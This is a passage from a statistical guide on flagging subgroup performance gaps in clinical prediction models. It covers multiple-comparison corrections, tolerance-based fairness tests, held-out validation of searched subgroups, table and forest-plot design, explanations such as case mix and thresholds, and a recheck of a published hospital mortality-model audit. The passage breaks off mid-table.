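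The stricter guarantee reduces power. A comparison with 80% power at the 5% level has only 41% power after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. In a safety audit, more false flags are often acceptable in exchange for fewer missed gaps, so Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% is a reasonable choice if someone will follow up every flag. Holm suits a published claim about a particular subgroup, or a decision that is hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the model from one group of patients.

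Authors could exploit the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by adding comparisons that are sure to be flagged. Each obvious gap raises the p-value limit for the other rows, which makes doubtful gaps easier to flag. Fixing the list of comparisons in the protocol prevents this.

When subgroups overlap heavily, Holm is stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst-case correlation between their results. Adu Bonsu used the Romano-Wolf procedure for 158 overlapping subgroups. It resamples patients 2,000 times to estimate how the subgroups' chance errors are correlated, then tests the results in order from strongest to weakest, as Holm does.

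### How the meval toolbox sets its flags

The meval toolbox, which Sutariya and Petersen released in December 2025, automates most of these choices. The user supplies the predictions, the true outcomes and the patient characteristics, and the program then takes these steps:

1. It forms every subgroup that meets the user's minimum size and uses no more than the chosen number of characteristics.
2. It compares each subgroup with its complementary group, the patients who differ on every defining characteristic.
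3. It tests each difference with the studentized permutation test.
4. It applies Holm's correction.
5. It prints one asterisk for a p-value of 0.01 or less, two for 0.001 or less, and "ns" for anything higher.

These limits are stricter than the usual 0.05. In the example with five p-values, Holm's adjusted values are 0.005, 0.032, 0.036, 0.08 and 0.30, so only the first would get an asterisk. Readers used to the 0.05 convention may think "ns" means the evidence is weaker than it is.

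The number of shuffles also limits which flags a subgroup can get. A permutation p-value cannot fall much below 1 divided by the number of shuffles, which is 0.001 for 1,000 shuffles. With 20 subgroups, the Holm correction raises this to 0.02, so no subgroup can get an asterisk, however badly the model performs in it. At least about 2,000 shuffles are needed for one asterisk to be possible, and about 20,000 for two.

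The program's figures show only the "most interesting" subgroups. The program ranks subgroups by p-value and by the size of the gap, adds the two ranks and displays those with the best totals. This is convenient for exploring, but a reader who sees ten striking rows cannot tell whether the program tested 12 subgroups or 300. The program also returns the full results, which authors should publish.

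### Flagging only gaps above a tolerance

With enough patients, even a trivial gap gets a flag. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid this by testing whether each gap exceeds a tolerance. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and a target, such as the whole sample's result.
2. Calculate each subgroup's gap from the target.
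3. Resample all patients with replacement many times, recalculate every gap, and estimate its standard error from how much it varies.
4. Subtract the tolerance from the observed gap, divide by the standard error, and convert the result into a one-sided p-value.
5. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to these p-values.

The invented hospital's model has a sensitivity on the portable X-ray machine 12.5 points below the whole sample's, with a standard error of about 4.2 points. Testing whether the shortfall exceeds the 5-point tolerance gives *z* = (12.5 − 5)/4.2 = 1.8 and a *p* of about 0.04. The evidence that there is some gap is much stronger (*p* = 0.0005).

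Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, false flags make up on average no more than the chosen share of all flags. The proof applies to separate groups, and to overlapping groups if the measure scores each patient as right or wrong. It assumes that the target is known in advance. In simulations where they estimated the target from the same data, the false discovery rate still stayed well below the 10% limit. The method needs a measure that averages one score per patient, so it works for sensitivity and specificity but not the AUROC.

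They applied the method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people grouped by race, sex and age. Earlier work had found more false positives among African-American defendants. The new analysis tested for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average and flagged nearly every group under 25. Part of the problem was therefore age, which a table by race alone would not have shown.

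Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for declaring that a model performs adequately in a subgroup than for flagging it, because they consider false reassurance worse than a false flag. They calculate limits for all the gaps that hold simultaneously with, say, 95% probability. In each resample, they record the largest chance error in any subgroup, after scaling for group size, then make the limits wide enough to cover 95% of these largest errors. In simulations with a 90% target, all the limits held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 observations and in 88% to 91% with 1,600, so the guarantee is unreliable in small audits.

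### Subgroups found by searching the data

All these corrections require the analyst to know how many comparisons were made. An algorithm that searches for patients for whom the model performs poorly makes thousands of comparisons, most of which never appear in a table.

When many subgroups are compared, the one with the worst measured performance tends to look worse than it is, because chance error helped put it last. Testing that subgroup on the same patients counts the same error again, as evidence of a real gap.

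*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a search method called AFISP. The researchers applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. AFISP finds the tenth of the data in which the model performs worst, and a second algorithm then describes those patients with simple rules, such as "anemia and nonspecific lung disease". This produced 13 subgroups with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.986 overall.

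The researchers tested each subgroup against a minimum AUROC of 0.944 on the same hospital stays and reported that every p-value was below 0.0001 after Holm's correction. But the correction covered only the subgroups that the search had already selected. An exhaustive search of the same characteristics, with at most two per subgroup, considered 34,716 candidates. If none had a true gap, about 1,700 would still have a p-value below 0.05.

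One of the p-values also conflicts with its confidence interval. The model had an AUROC of 0.92 (0.90 to 0.95) in patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection. That interval includes 0.944 and implies a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. The test used 100 bootstrap AUROCs per subgroup and probably treated them as independent measurements, which would make the standard error ten times too small. If so, almost any gap would become significant with enough resamples.

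Chance is still a poor explanation for the worst subgroup's performance. Its AUROC of 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84) is almost nine standard errors below the minimum, a gap that would remain statistically significant even after correcting for all 34,716 candidates. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend AFISP for generating hypotheses, and it is well suited to that.

Held-out data solve the problem of selection. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the evaluation data in two, searching one part for a short list of subgroups, and testing only those subgroups on the other part. Because the second part played no role in the choice, its p-values are valid and selection does not exaggerate the estimated gaps. The correction only has to cover the short list, which for AFISP would be 13 comparisons. The analyst has to split by patient, so that no one has records in both parts, and fix the rules that define the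 subgroups before opening the second part. Testing on half the events makes standard errors about 41% larger.

The tree method in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, published in August 2026, follows part of this advice. It tests whether the gap between predicted and observed risk varies with any patient characteristic, splits the patients on the characteristic with the smallest p-value, and repeats the process within each resulting group. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no true gaps, it rarely found a false pattern, making a split in 4.8% of runs. The gaps it estimates in the final subgroups may still be inaccurate, and the paper describes them as exploratory.

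The researchers split data on 30,510 heart attack patients, using 20% to fit the prediction models, 60% to find subgroups and 20% to check them. The subgroups' gaps in the checking data correlated strongly with their gaps in the data used to find them, especially when the researchers ignored subgroups with fewer than 50 patients. This is good evidence that the overall pattern was real. Confirming the gap in a particular subgroup would also require an estimate, a confidence interval and a test corrected for multiple comparisons, all for that subgroup in the checking data.

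Held-out data cannot correct for a gap that the subgroup's definition creates. The search by Bissoto and colleagues used the model's own predictions to form groups, and one group consisted mainly of patients with positive predictions. In that group, the model's sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity was 0.02. Any model would show this pattern among patients it predicts to be positive, so the gap would reappear in new data without revealing anything about who those patients are.

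### The finished table

Readers should be able to check every flag using only the table, as they can with the next one, for the invented hospital. This table adds specificity, assuming the model gives a correct negative prediction to 704 of 780 women, 736 of 820 men, 189 of 220 patients on the portable machine and 1,251 of 1,380 on the fixed one.

| Measure | Subgroup | Patients | Event count | Estimate (95% interval) | Difference from comparator (95% interval) | Adjusted *p* | Flag |
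|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Women | 960 | 180 | 82.8% (76.6 to 87.6) | −4.0 (−11.3 to 3.0) | 0.52 | Undetermined |
| Sensitivity | Men | 1,040 | 220 | 86.8% (81.7 to 90.7) | Comparator | – | – |
| Sensitivity | Portable machine | 300 | 80 | 72.5% (61.9 to 81.1) | −15.6 (−26.7 to −6.2) | 0.002 | Gap shown |
| Sensitivity | Fixed machine | 1,700 | 320 | 88.1% (84.1 to 91.2) | Comparator | – | – |
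| Specificity | Women | 960 | 780 | 90.3% (88.0 to 92.1) | 0.5 (−2.5 to 3.4) | 0.74 | Important gap ruled out |
| Specificity | Men | 1,040 | 820 | 89.8% (87.5 to 91.6) | Comparator | – | – |
| Specificity | Portable machine | 300 | 220 | 85.9% (80.7 to 89.9) | −4.7 (−10.2 to −0.4) | 0.09 | Undetermined |
| Specificity | Fixed machine | 1,700 | 1,380 | 90.7% (89.0 to 92.1) | Comparator | – | – |

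These footnotes belong under it:

- The protocol fixed the subgroups, comparators, measures and margin before the analysis. The table shows every comparison we tested.
- Event count: patients with pneumonia for sensitivity, patients without it for specificity.
- Differences are in percentage points, subgroup minus comparator. The 95% intervals (Wilson for estimates, Newcombe for differences) are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.
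- The p-values come from two-sample *z* tests with Holm's correction for four comparisons.
- Gap shown: the adjusted p-value is below 0.05, and the data do not rule out an important gap.
- Important gap ruled out: the interval for the difference, widened to 98.75% to allow for four comparisons, lies entirely within 5 points of zero.
- Undetermined: neither of the above. This is not evidence of equal performance.

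If a search found the subgroup, another footnote should give the number of patients the search used, and the row should contain only results from the held-out patients.

### Why three flag states

An asterisk or bold type is either present or absent, and its absence can mean several things. Roy and colleagues note that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it left out the characteristic that matters, or because the group was too small for the test to detect one. Adding a third state to the flag separates small groups from those in which the data exclude an important gap, but it cannot show that a characteristic was left out.

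In the example, women get different flags for the two measures. The event counts for specificity are about four times as high, so only the specificity interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap of 5 points.

Without the footnote about intervals, the row for the portable machine's specificity would look like an error. Its interval for the difference excludes zero, and the unadjusted p-value is 0.03, but Holm's correction raises the p-value to 0.09. Under Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, the row would get a flag, since its adjusted p-value would be 0.06. A hospital looking for safety problems could reasonably investigate the machine's false alarms as well as its missed cases.

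The second state uses a wider interval to reduce the risk of wrongly ruling out an important gap. If 20 subgroups each had a true gap exactly at the margin, ordinary 95% intervals would make this error for at least one of them in up to 40% of evaluations. The widened interval for women's specificity runs from −3.3 to 4.3 points, which is still within the margin. Under the footnotes, a row whose difference is significant but too small to matter gets the second state and still shows its adjusted p-value.

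### Two published tables

*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models that predict whether nursing home residents will need help with nine activities of daily living (ADLs), such as eating and walking. Its subgroup tables give AUROCs with standard deviations. For current needs, one set of models has an AUROC of 0.695 ± 0.025 in men and 0.687 ± 0.037 in women, and the last column reads "some ADLs *p* < 0.05".

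The ± figures describe how much the AUROC varies between the nine activities, not chance error. With 843,836 patients, the standard error of a single AUROC in men is probably about 0.001, so a reader who takes ± 0.025 for a confidence interval would think the estimates far less precise than they are. The last column doesn't show which activities differed, by how much or in whose favor. If the nine tests were independent and there were no true gaps, at least one p-value would be below 0.05 in 37% of evaluations. The table by sex covers eight sets of nine tests, and Ngana and colleagues name neither the test nor a correction. They do warn that significance means little in such a large sample and that similar AUROCs don't establish fairness. Readers could judge the gaps if the table gave a difference and an interval for each activity.

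*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* (Saquand, Naderalvojoud and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, small samples. Its model finds chemotherapy side effects in doctors' notes. A table reports F1 scores of 1.00 in Black patients, 0.71 in Asian patients, 0.63 in White patients and 0.79 in others, without confidence intervals or patient counts. The test set had 106 patients, and 3.8% of the full cohort were Black, so the perfect score probably comes from about four people.

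The table reports tests of nine characteristics, with two p-values in bold: 0.02 for ethnicity and 0.04 for the number of symptom types. According to a note, the p-values are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. With nine tests, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all raise the smaller p-value to 0.18, so neither characteristic would be flagged after adjustment. The paper also reports "performance parity" across cancer types (*p* = 0.7), although the scores range from 0.46 for head and neck cancer to 0.99 for skin cancer. In a table with three flag states, these rows would be marked undetermined.

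### Forest plots

A forest plot shows the same results with one row per subgroup, a point for the estimate and a horizontal line for its interval. Many authors plot each subgroup's own result, which encourages readers to judge gaps by whether the intervals overlap. Plotting each subgroup's difference from the comparator avoids this. The plot then needs a vertical line at zero and a shaded band for the margin. An interval entirely inside the band suggests that any gap is unimportant, and one that extends past both sides of the band shows that the group is too small to settle the question.

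Bissoto and colleagues use filled points for subgroups that differ significantly from everyone else and hollow points for the others, with separate panels for group size and disease frequency. The filled points are useful because a confidence interval can exclude zero even when the difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, as with the portable machine's specificity. A third symbol can mark subgroups in which the data rule out an important gap. Printing event counts beside the rows also helps, because the longest intervals draw the eye but are the least informative. For O/E ratios, the axis should be logarithmic, with the vertical line at 1.

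The rows should follow the order in the protocol. Sorting them by the size of the gap puts the smallest groups at both ends, because their estimates have the largest chance errors. Subgroups without a valid interval should keep their row, and meval marks them with a dashed line.

Forest plots are also useful for comparing hospitals, but flags are less useful there. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, expect a model's performance to vary between hospitals because patients and care differ. They also cite a review in which 79% of published validation studies of covid-19 models had fewer than 100 events. If 30 hospitals each had that few events, corrected tests would miss most real differences. A new hospital would learn more about what to expect from an estimate of how widely the true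 results are spread, printed below the rows, than from a flag on any one of the 30.

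## From a statistical difference to a real performance gap

A corrected test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap. The gap may still come from the measure, the mix of patients or the data, and the right response depends on the cause. Analysts can check most of these explanations with the data they used for the table.

### Outcome frequency

Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognize malignant skin lesions and tested it on a fifth of a public dataset. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but none of the differences in AUROC was significant. They concluded that the accuracy gaps mainly reflect how common malignant lesions are in each subgroup, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

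To check this explanation, the analyst recalculates each group's accuracy at the same outcome frequency *π*:

accuracy = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × specificity

In the earlier example of two groups with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, accuracy was 88.5% at a prevalence of 5% and 81.0% at 30%. With *π* set to 20%, accuracy is 84% in both groups. If a gap remains after this step, the groups also differ in sensitivity or specificity.

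The skin lesion model needs this check because malignant lesions are rare in the dataset, which makes its AUROCs less precise than its accuracies. The test could therefore miss subgroups in which the model ranks lesions less well.

### Case mix

One group's patients may be harder to classify, for example because their disease is at an earlier stage. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation, which compares a subgroup with the whole sample after weighting the sample to resemble the subgroup:

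1. Choose the characteristics that might explain the gap, such as age and severity.
2. From those characteristics, estimate each patient's probability of belonging to the subgroup.
3. Recalculate the whole sample's result with these probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract it from the subgroup's own result.

If the difference is close to zero, the chosen characteristics can account for the gap. In the earlier example of a model that gives every patient the correct risk, sensitivity was 83% in older patients and 68% in the whole sample. Half of the older patients had the higher risk, compared with 30% of the sample. After weighting, half of the sample also had the higher risk, and sensitivity in the sample rose to 83%.

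When the analyst suspects that a single characteristic explains the gap, it is simpler to compare the groups within categories of that characteristic. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models that detect findings in chest X-rays. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly between patients with different types of insurance in 116 of the models. But patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the images from Medicare patients and only about 30% of those from patients with Medicaid or private insurance. Among patients in the same age band, the difference was significant in only 18 models.

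Splitting the data also reduces power, but that was not the main reason. The median gap between the highest and lowest insurance groups was 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 expected by chance. Within age bands it was 6.3 points, only slightly more than the 5.4 expected by chance.

Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that comparing discrimination with calibration gives another clue. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If two groups differ only in the mix of those causes, a given set of characteristics carries the same risk in both, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUROC changes with the spread of risks. A diagnostic model usually infers a disease from its effects, such as symptoms. If the groups differ only in how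 common the disease is, the AUROC stays the same and calibration changes.

Case mix is therefore a plausible reason for a lower AUROC in one group when a prognostic model is well calibrated in both, but it is a less plausible reason for a diagnostic model. In 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models, the variance of the change in AUROC from the original study to the validation study was 8.2 times as large (3.4 to 15.1) for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, though, and many diagnostic models also use causes such as age as predictors, so exceptions are likely.

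### Different operating points at one threshold

For their second case study, Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray model on 1,757 images from five racial groups. They focused on the label "no finding", for which a positive prediction means the X-ray looks normal, so specificity is the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model does not classify as normal. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUROC did not. Black and White patients had similar ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each curve.

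Analysts can check whether a gap comes from the threshold by marking each group's operating point on its ROC curve. They can also find the threshold in each group that gives the same false positive rate, such as 10%, and compare the groups' sensitivities at those thresholds. If the gap disappears in this comparison, it came from the original choice of threshold.

The case study is only weak evidence that the model ranks all groups equally well. Its test set had about 35 normal X-rays per racial group and more than 300 abnormal ones, so the specificities were much more precise than the AUROCs. With AUROCs near 0.8, one group's AUROC would have to differ from the others by about 0.09 to reach *p* < 0.05, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

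Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in far more data. In one of the two hospitals that recorded race, the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the 117 models. The median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference and the median gap was 6. No racial difference in AUROC was significant in either hospital. But an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.08 in the first hospital and 0.065 in the second to be significant, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

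Two groups with similar AUROCs can still have different error rates at the threshold, where doctors act on the prediction. A false positive for "no finding" is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) points out that such a patient then gets no treatment. If specificity for this label is 80% in one group and 70% in another, the model classifies 20 of every 100 sick patients as healthy in the first group and 30 in the second, even if the AUROCs are identical.

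A group with fewer false alarms may also have more missed cases. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median false positive rate of 13% in Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% in White patients. Median sensitivity was 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in White patients. The difference in missed cases is less certain than the difference in false alarms, because no racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant in that hospital as a whole.

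### Unequal labels and selective testing

Errors in the recorded diagnoses can create a gap in measured performance even when the model performs equally well in both groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, but a tenth of the patients recorded as having the disease in one group are healthy. The model gives a positive prediction to 10% of those healthy patients. Measured sensitivity in that group is therefore 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10%, or 77.5%, and the 7.5-point shortfall is due entirely to the incorrect diagnoses.

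When several doctors have labeled each image, analysts can compare how often the doctors disagree in each group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) calculated the average share of radiologists who disagreed with the majority and found no subgroup with disproportionate disagreement. It concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of the chest X-ray model's gaps. This method cannot detect mistakes that the radiologists share. A stronger method is to take a random sample from each group and check the diagnoses with a better test, such as a CT scan.

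Selective testing can make a model look better in the group that gets worse care. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and the model detects 80 in each group. Doctors order a confirmatory test for every patient with a positive prediction. In the first group, they also test everyone with a negative prediction and find the 20 missed cases. In the second, they test a quarter of these patients and find five. Sensitivity appears to be 80% in the first group and 94% (80/85) in the second.

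The analyst should therefore compare testing rates between groups, separately for positive and negative predictions. Counting each tested patient with a negative prediction four times would correct the second group's result if the tested patients resemble the untested ones. If doctors tested no patients with negative predictions, weighting cannot recover the missed cases. The same comparison is useful for missing predictors and rejected images. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data systematically leave out some patients, both ordinary subgroup results and controlled evaluations can be wrong, and that analysts need outside knowledge of how patients entered the dataset.

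### Scanners, views and hospitals

A model may perform differently in a subgroup because those patients were more often imaged with a particular scanner or X-ray view, or at a particular hospital. Analysts can check this by comparing subgroups within each scanner type, view or hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all hospitals, the racial difference in AUROC was significant in 40 models, compared with none in either hospital alone. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so the combined analysis was partly comparing hospitals.

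Smaller samples probably explain some of the change, because the median AUROC gap in the first hospital (0.060) was as large as in the combined data (0.059). The gaps in false positive rate were more robust. They were significant in 114 models when the researchers compared racial groups within hospitals, and in 88 when they also held the view and age band constant.

### Reading a table of 22,281 chest X-rays

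Bissoto and colleagues evaluated a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 22,281 test images. These are its results at a threshold of 0.5:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Frequency of cardiomegaly, recovered from the accuracy | about 21% | about 14% |

The AUROCs were similar. The model detects more cases in Black patients but also produces more false positives, which suggests different operating points. If the scores in each group follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, lowering the threshold for White patients until their false positive rate rose from 0.06 to 0.11 would raise their sensitivity from 0.43 to about 0.56. That would remove 13 of the 17 percentage points between the groups' sensitivities.

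The difference in frequency could produce a shift of this size even if the model's predicted risks were correct in both groups, because more Black patients would then have a risk above 50%. A calibration plot for each group would show whether this explains the shift, but the study reports accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC instead.

X-ray projection is another possible cause. In a posteroanterior (PA) image, the beam passes from back to front, usually while the patient stands. In an anteroposterior (AP) image, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The heart looks larger in AP images because it is further from the detector. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analyzed 112,104 chest X-rays and found higher odds of recorded cardiomegaly in AP images after adjusting for age and sex. It attributes such differences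 to both the imaging technique and sicker patients. The view can therefore affect the recorded diagnosis as well as the model's prediction.

But a different mix of these two views cannot by itself explain the lower specificity in Black patients. Specificity was 0.93 for PA images and 0.94 for AP images, so any mix of the two would have a specificity between those values, and the specificity in Black patients was 0.89. A table of specificity by race and view would show whether the gap exists within each view, but the paper does not include one.

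The statistical tests also treat every image as independent. In the test data from the same hospital, patients had about three images each. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among these patients, so that only chance could produce a gap, tests that counted images gave *p* < 0.05 for 52% of the comparisons of false positive rates, compared with 5% for tests that resampled patients. The direction of the gap also varies between models. Lotfinia and colleagues had 117 models covering 13 findings, and Black patients at that hospital had the lowest sensitivity in 69 of them.

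Some results in the 26 October 2026 version of Bissoto and colleagues' paper conflict. The AUROC was 0.88 in patients under 60 and 0.83 in older patients, each with a confidence interval of ±0.01. This difference is about seven times its standard error. Even with the least favorable rounding, it would be 3.7 times its standard error and remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 comparisons. Yet the paper reports only one significant AUROC difference, in a subgroup that the search algorithm formed mainly from positive predictions. An age difference is plausible, since Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC differences between age bands in 64 of their models. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether the printed AUROCs or the flags are wrong.

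Two rows also contain impossible combinations, because accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity.

| Patients who also had | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Printed specificity | 1 minus printed specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lung lesion | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The numbers would fit if these two cells contained the false positive rate instead of the specificity. Until the authors clarify which rate they reported, the two values are not reliable evidence of a severe problem.

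### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A separate threshold for each group | Sensitivity and specificity, in opposite directions | Predicted risks and the AUROC in each group |
| Recalibrating the risks in each group | The O/E ratio, and sensitivity and specificity at the shared threshold | The AUROC in each group, if the order of patients is unchanged |
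| A separate threshold for each X-ray view | The operating point for each view | Gaps between groups within a view |
| Retraining on more or better data | Possibly every measure | Errors in the labels, unless someone corrects them |
| Specialist review of the group's cases | Who makes the decision | The model's predictions |

Recalibration is the natural first step if the predicted risks are wrong. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that a diabetes model that omitted ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants. Adding ethnicity gave that group a benefit equivalent to 32 fewer people with diabetes per 10,000 (16 to 49).

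If the predicted risks are already correct, using a separate threshold for each group means that two patients with the same risk can get different treatment, and staff must know each patient's group. When the X-ray view causes the gap, setting a threshold for each view avoids both problems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses this way.

Retraining is necessary when the model ranks patients poorly in one group, but it may not help with a shifted operating point. Lotfinia and colleagues retrained the part of their models that converts images into numerical features, using equal numbers of images from each racial group. The median racial gap in false positive rate was 9.6 percentage points with the retrained versions and 9.2 with publicly available ones. They recommend examining the threshold first, but did not test changing it.

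Bissoto and colleagues retrained their model to do better in a subgroup with many pacemaker patients. The average of sensitivity and specificity in pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but with only 200 annotated images, chance could explain the improvement.

### Should a fair model perform equally in every group?

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They examined groups that differ in their characteristics, the risk associated with those characteristics, how common the disease is, or how it appears. In each situation, even the best possible model with unlimited and representative data may perform unequally on some measures. Equal sensitivity and specificity are guaranteed only if the groups differ only in how common the disease is and the model does not use group membership.

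They recommend adding controlled evaluations to the usual subgroup table. One option is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. In the earlier example where the predicted risks are correct, this comparison would show no difference between the age groups, despite the gap in sensitivity.

Aiming for equality can also do harm, because the easiest way to close a gap is often to make results worse for the better-served group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated giving a diabetes prevention program to a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants by 25 per 10,000, but left both groups worse off because so many people received the program unnecessarily.

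There is still a good case for acting on the unadjusted gap. Patients whose disease goes undetected are harmed whether the cause is the model, the case mix or the scanner. This is why Collins and colleagues want researchers to report groups with poorer accuracy. Adjustment can also hide a faulty model, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model may work badly in severely ill patients because its training data contained few of them. If a subgroup has many such patients, adjusting for severity removes the gap, but those patients still get bad predictions.

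Bissoto and colleagues recommend sending patients from a poorly served group to specialist review even if nobody can explain the gap. This is sensible, because extra review and monitoring do not depend on the cause, whereas changing a threshold or retraining the model to address the wrong cause can create new errors.

### How many patients a gap affects

To judge whether a gap matters clinically, readers can convert it into patients:

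extra missed cases per 1,000 people = 1,000 × prevalence × gap in sensitivity

extra false alarms per 1,000 people = 1,000 × (1 − prevalence) × gap in specificity

At a prevalence of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 people have the disease, so a sensitivity gap of 0.10 means five more missed cases. At 30%, it means 30 more missed cases. A specificity gap of 0.10 means 95 more false alarms per 1,000 people at 5% prevalence and 70 more at 30%.

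In the cardiomegaly study, the reported results imply that the model misses about 84 cases and raises about 87 false alarms per 1,000 images of Black patients. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same in Black patients as in White patients, it would miss about 120 cases and raise about 47 false alarms. Whether Black patients are worse off at the current threshold therefore depends on how much harm a missed enlarged heart does compared with an unnecessary follow-up scan.

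The confidence limits need converting too. At the invented hospital, 27% of patients X-rayed on the portable machine have pneumonia, and sensitivity is 15.6 points lower than on the fixed machine. That means about 42 more missed cases per 1,000 patients X-rayed on the portable machine, with a confidence interval from 17 to 71. A hospital that considers ten extra missed cases per 1,000 unacceptable can act on this result without waiting for a more precise estimate, because even the lower limit is above ten.

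## Rechecking the flags in a published hospital audit

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Stanford's health system was considering them for advance care planning, in which clinicians talk with seriously ill patients about the care they want. The paper gives the numerator and denominator behind almost every result, so readers can recalculate its flags. Most of the flags on sensitivity come from the method used to calculate the confidence intervals.

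### How the audit worked

One model, the End of Life Care Index, comes with Epic's health record software and uses 46 predictors. Stanford built the other, which uses 13,189 predictors and covers only patients in hospital. The audit included three settings and five combinations of setting and model.

| Setting | Model | Threshold | Records | Positive labels | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
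| Primary care | Epic | 15% | 338 | 68 | 25/68 (37%) |
| Inpatient oncology | Epic | 45% | 150 | 105 | 28/105 (27%) |
| Inpatient oncology | Stanford | 25% | 114 | 79 | 70/79 (89%) |
| Hospital medicine | Epic | 45% | 305 | 133 | 26/133 (20%) |
| Hospital medicine | Stanford | 25% | 225 | 99 | 68/99 (69%) |

To avoid waiting years for outcomes, the researchers asked doctors the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died within one year (two years in primary care)? An answer of "no" counted as a positive label, whether or not the patient later died. Sensitivity is therefore the share of patients with a positive label for whom the model also gave a positive prediction.

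Lu and colleagues split the results by sex, ten-year age band, ethnicity and race combined, and ethnicity, race and sex combined. They calculated confidence intervals for sensitivity using the basic bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, then compared each subgroup's interval with the whole sample's. They printed a subgroup's result in bold if it was worse than the whole sample's and the two intervals did not overlap. They also warned that any type of result based on fewer than ten patients was inconclusive.

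All ten clinicians and program leads who saw the results said subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model.

### What the bold type rests on

The paper's tables show only subgroups with at least one flag. The *Supplement* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) shows all 171 subgroup rows. Sensitivity can be calculated only for the 143 rows that contain at least one positive label. The researchers put 37 of the 143 sensitivities in bold and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

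In 33 of the 37 rows, the model missed every patient with a positive label. The bootstrap interval for such a row runs from 0 to 0, so it can never overlap the whole sample's interval. Every row with no successes is therefore flagged in bold, including 17 that contain only one positive label. The Epic model's overall sensitivity in oncology is 27%. If its true sensitivity in a subgroup is the same, and the subgroup has one patient with a positive label, there is a 73% chance of a flag. Wilson's interval for 0 out of 1 is much wider than the bootstrap interval, running from 0 to 0.79.

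If Lu and colleagues had used Wilson intervals with the same overlap rule, only seven of the 37 flags would remain, each based on six or fewer patients. Four of the seven flagged rows have only one positive label each. Lu and colleagues noticed the zero-width intervals and wrote that in future they would use an exact method such as Clopper-Pearson, which they had already used for the frequency of positive labels.

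The confidence intervals for the O/E ratios have a similar fault when everyone in a group has the event, because the logarithmic formula then gives a standard error of zero. All five non-Hispanic women of "Other" race in oncology had a positive label, and the audit lists the Epic model's O/E ratio for them as 4.9, with an interval from 4.9 to 4.9. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 5, converted to an O/E ratio, runs from about 2.8 to 4.9, which overlaps the whole sample's interval of 2.7 to 3.4.

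### The five larger flags, recalculated

Excluding groups of fewer than ten, which the researchers caution about, leaves five of the 37 flags, all for the Epic model. The last two columns of the next table are new calculations from the published counts. The *p*-values are uncorrected and come from Fisher's exact test, comparing each group with everyone outside it.

| Subgroup | Subgroup's sensitivity | Complement's sensitivity | Published interval | Wilson interval | *p* |
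|---|---|---|---|---|---|
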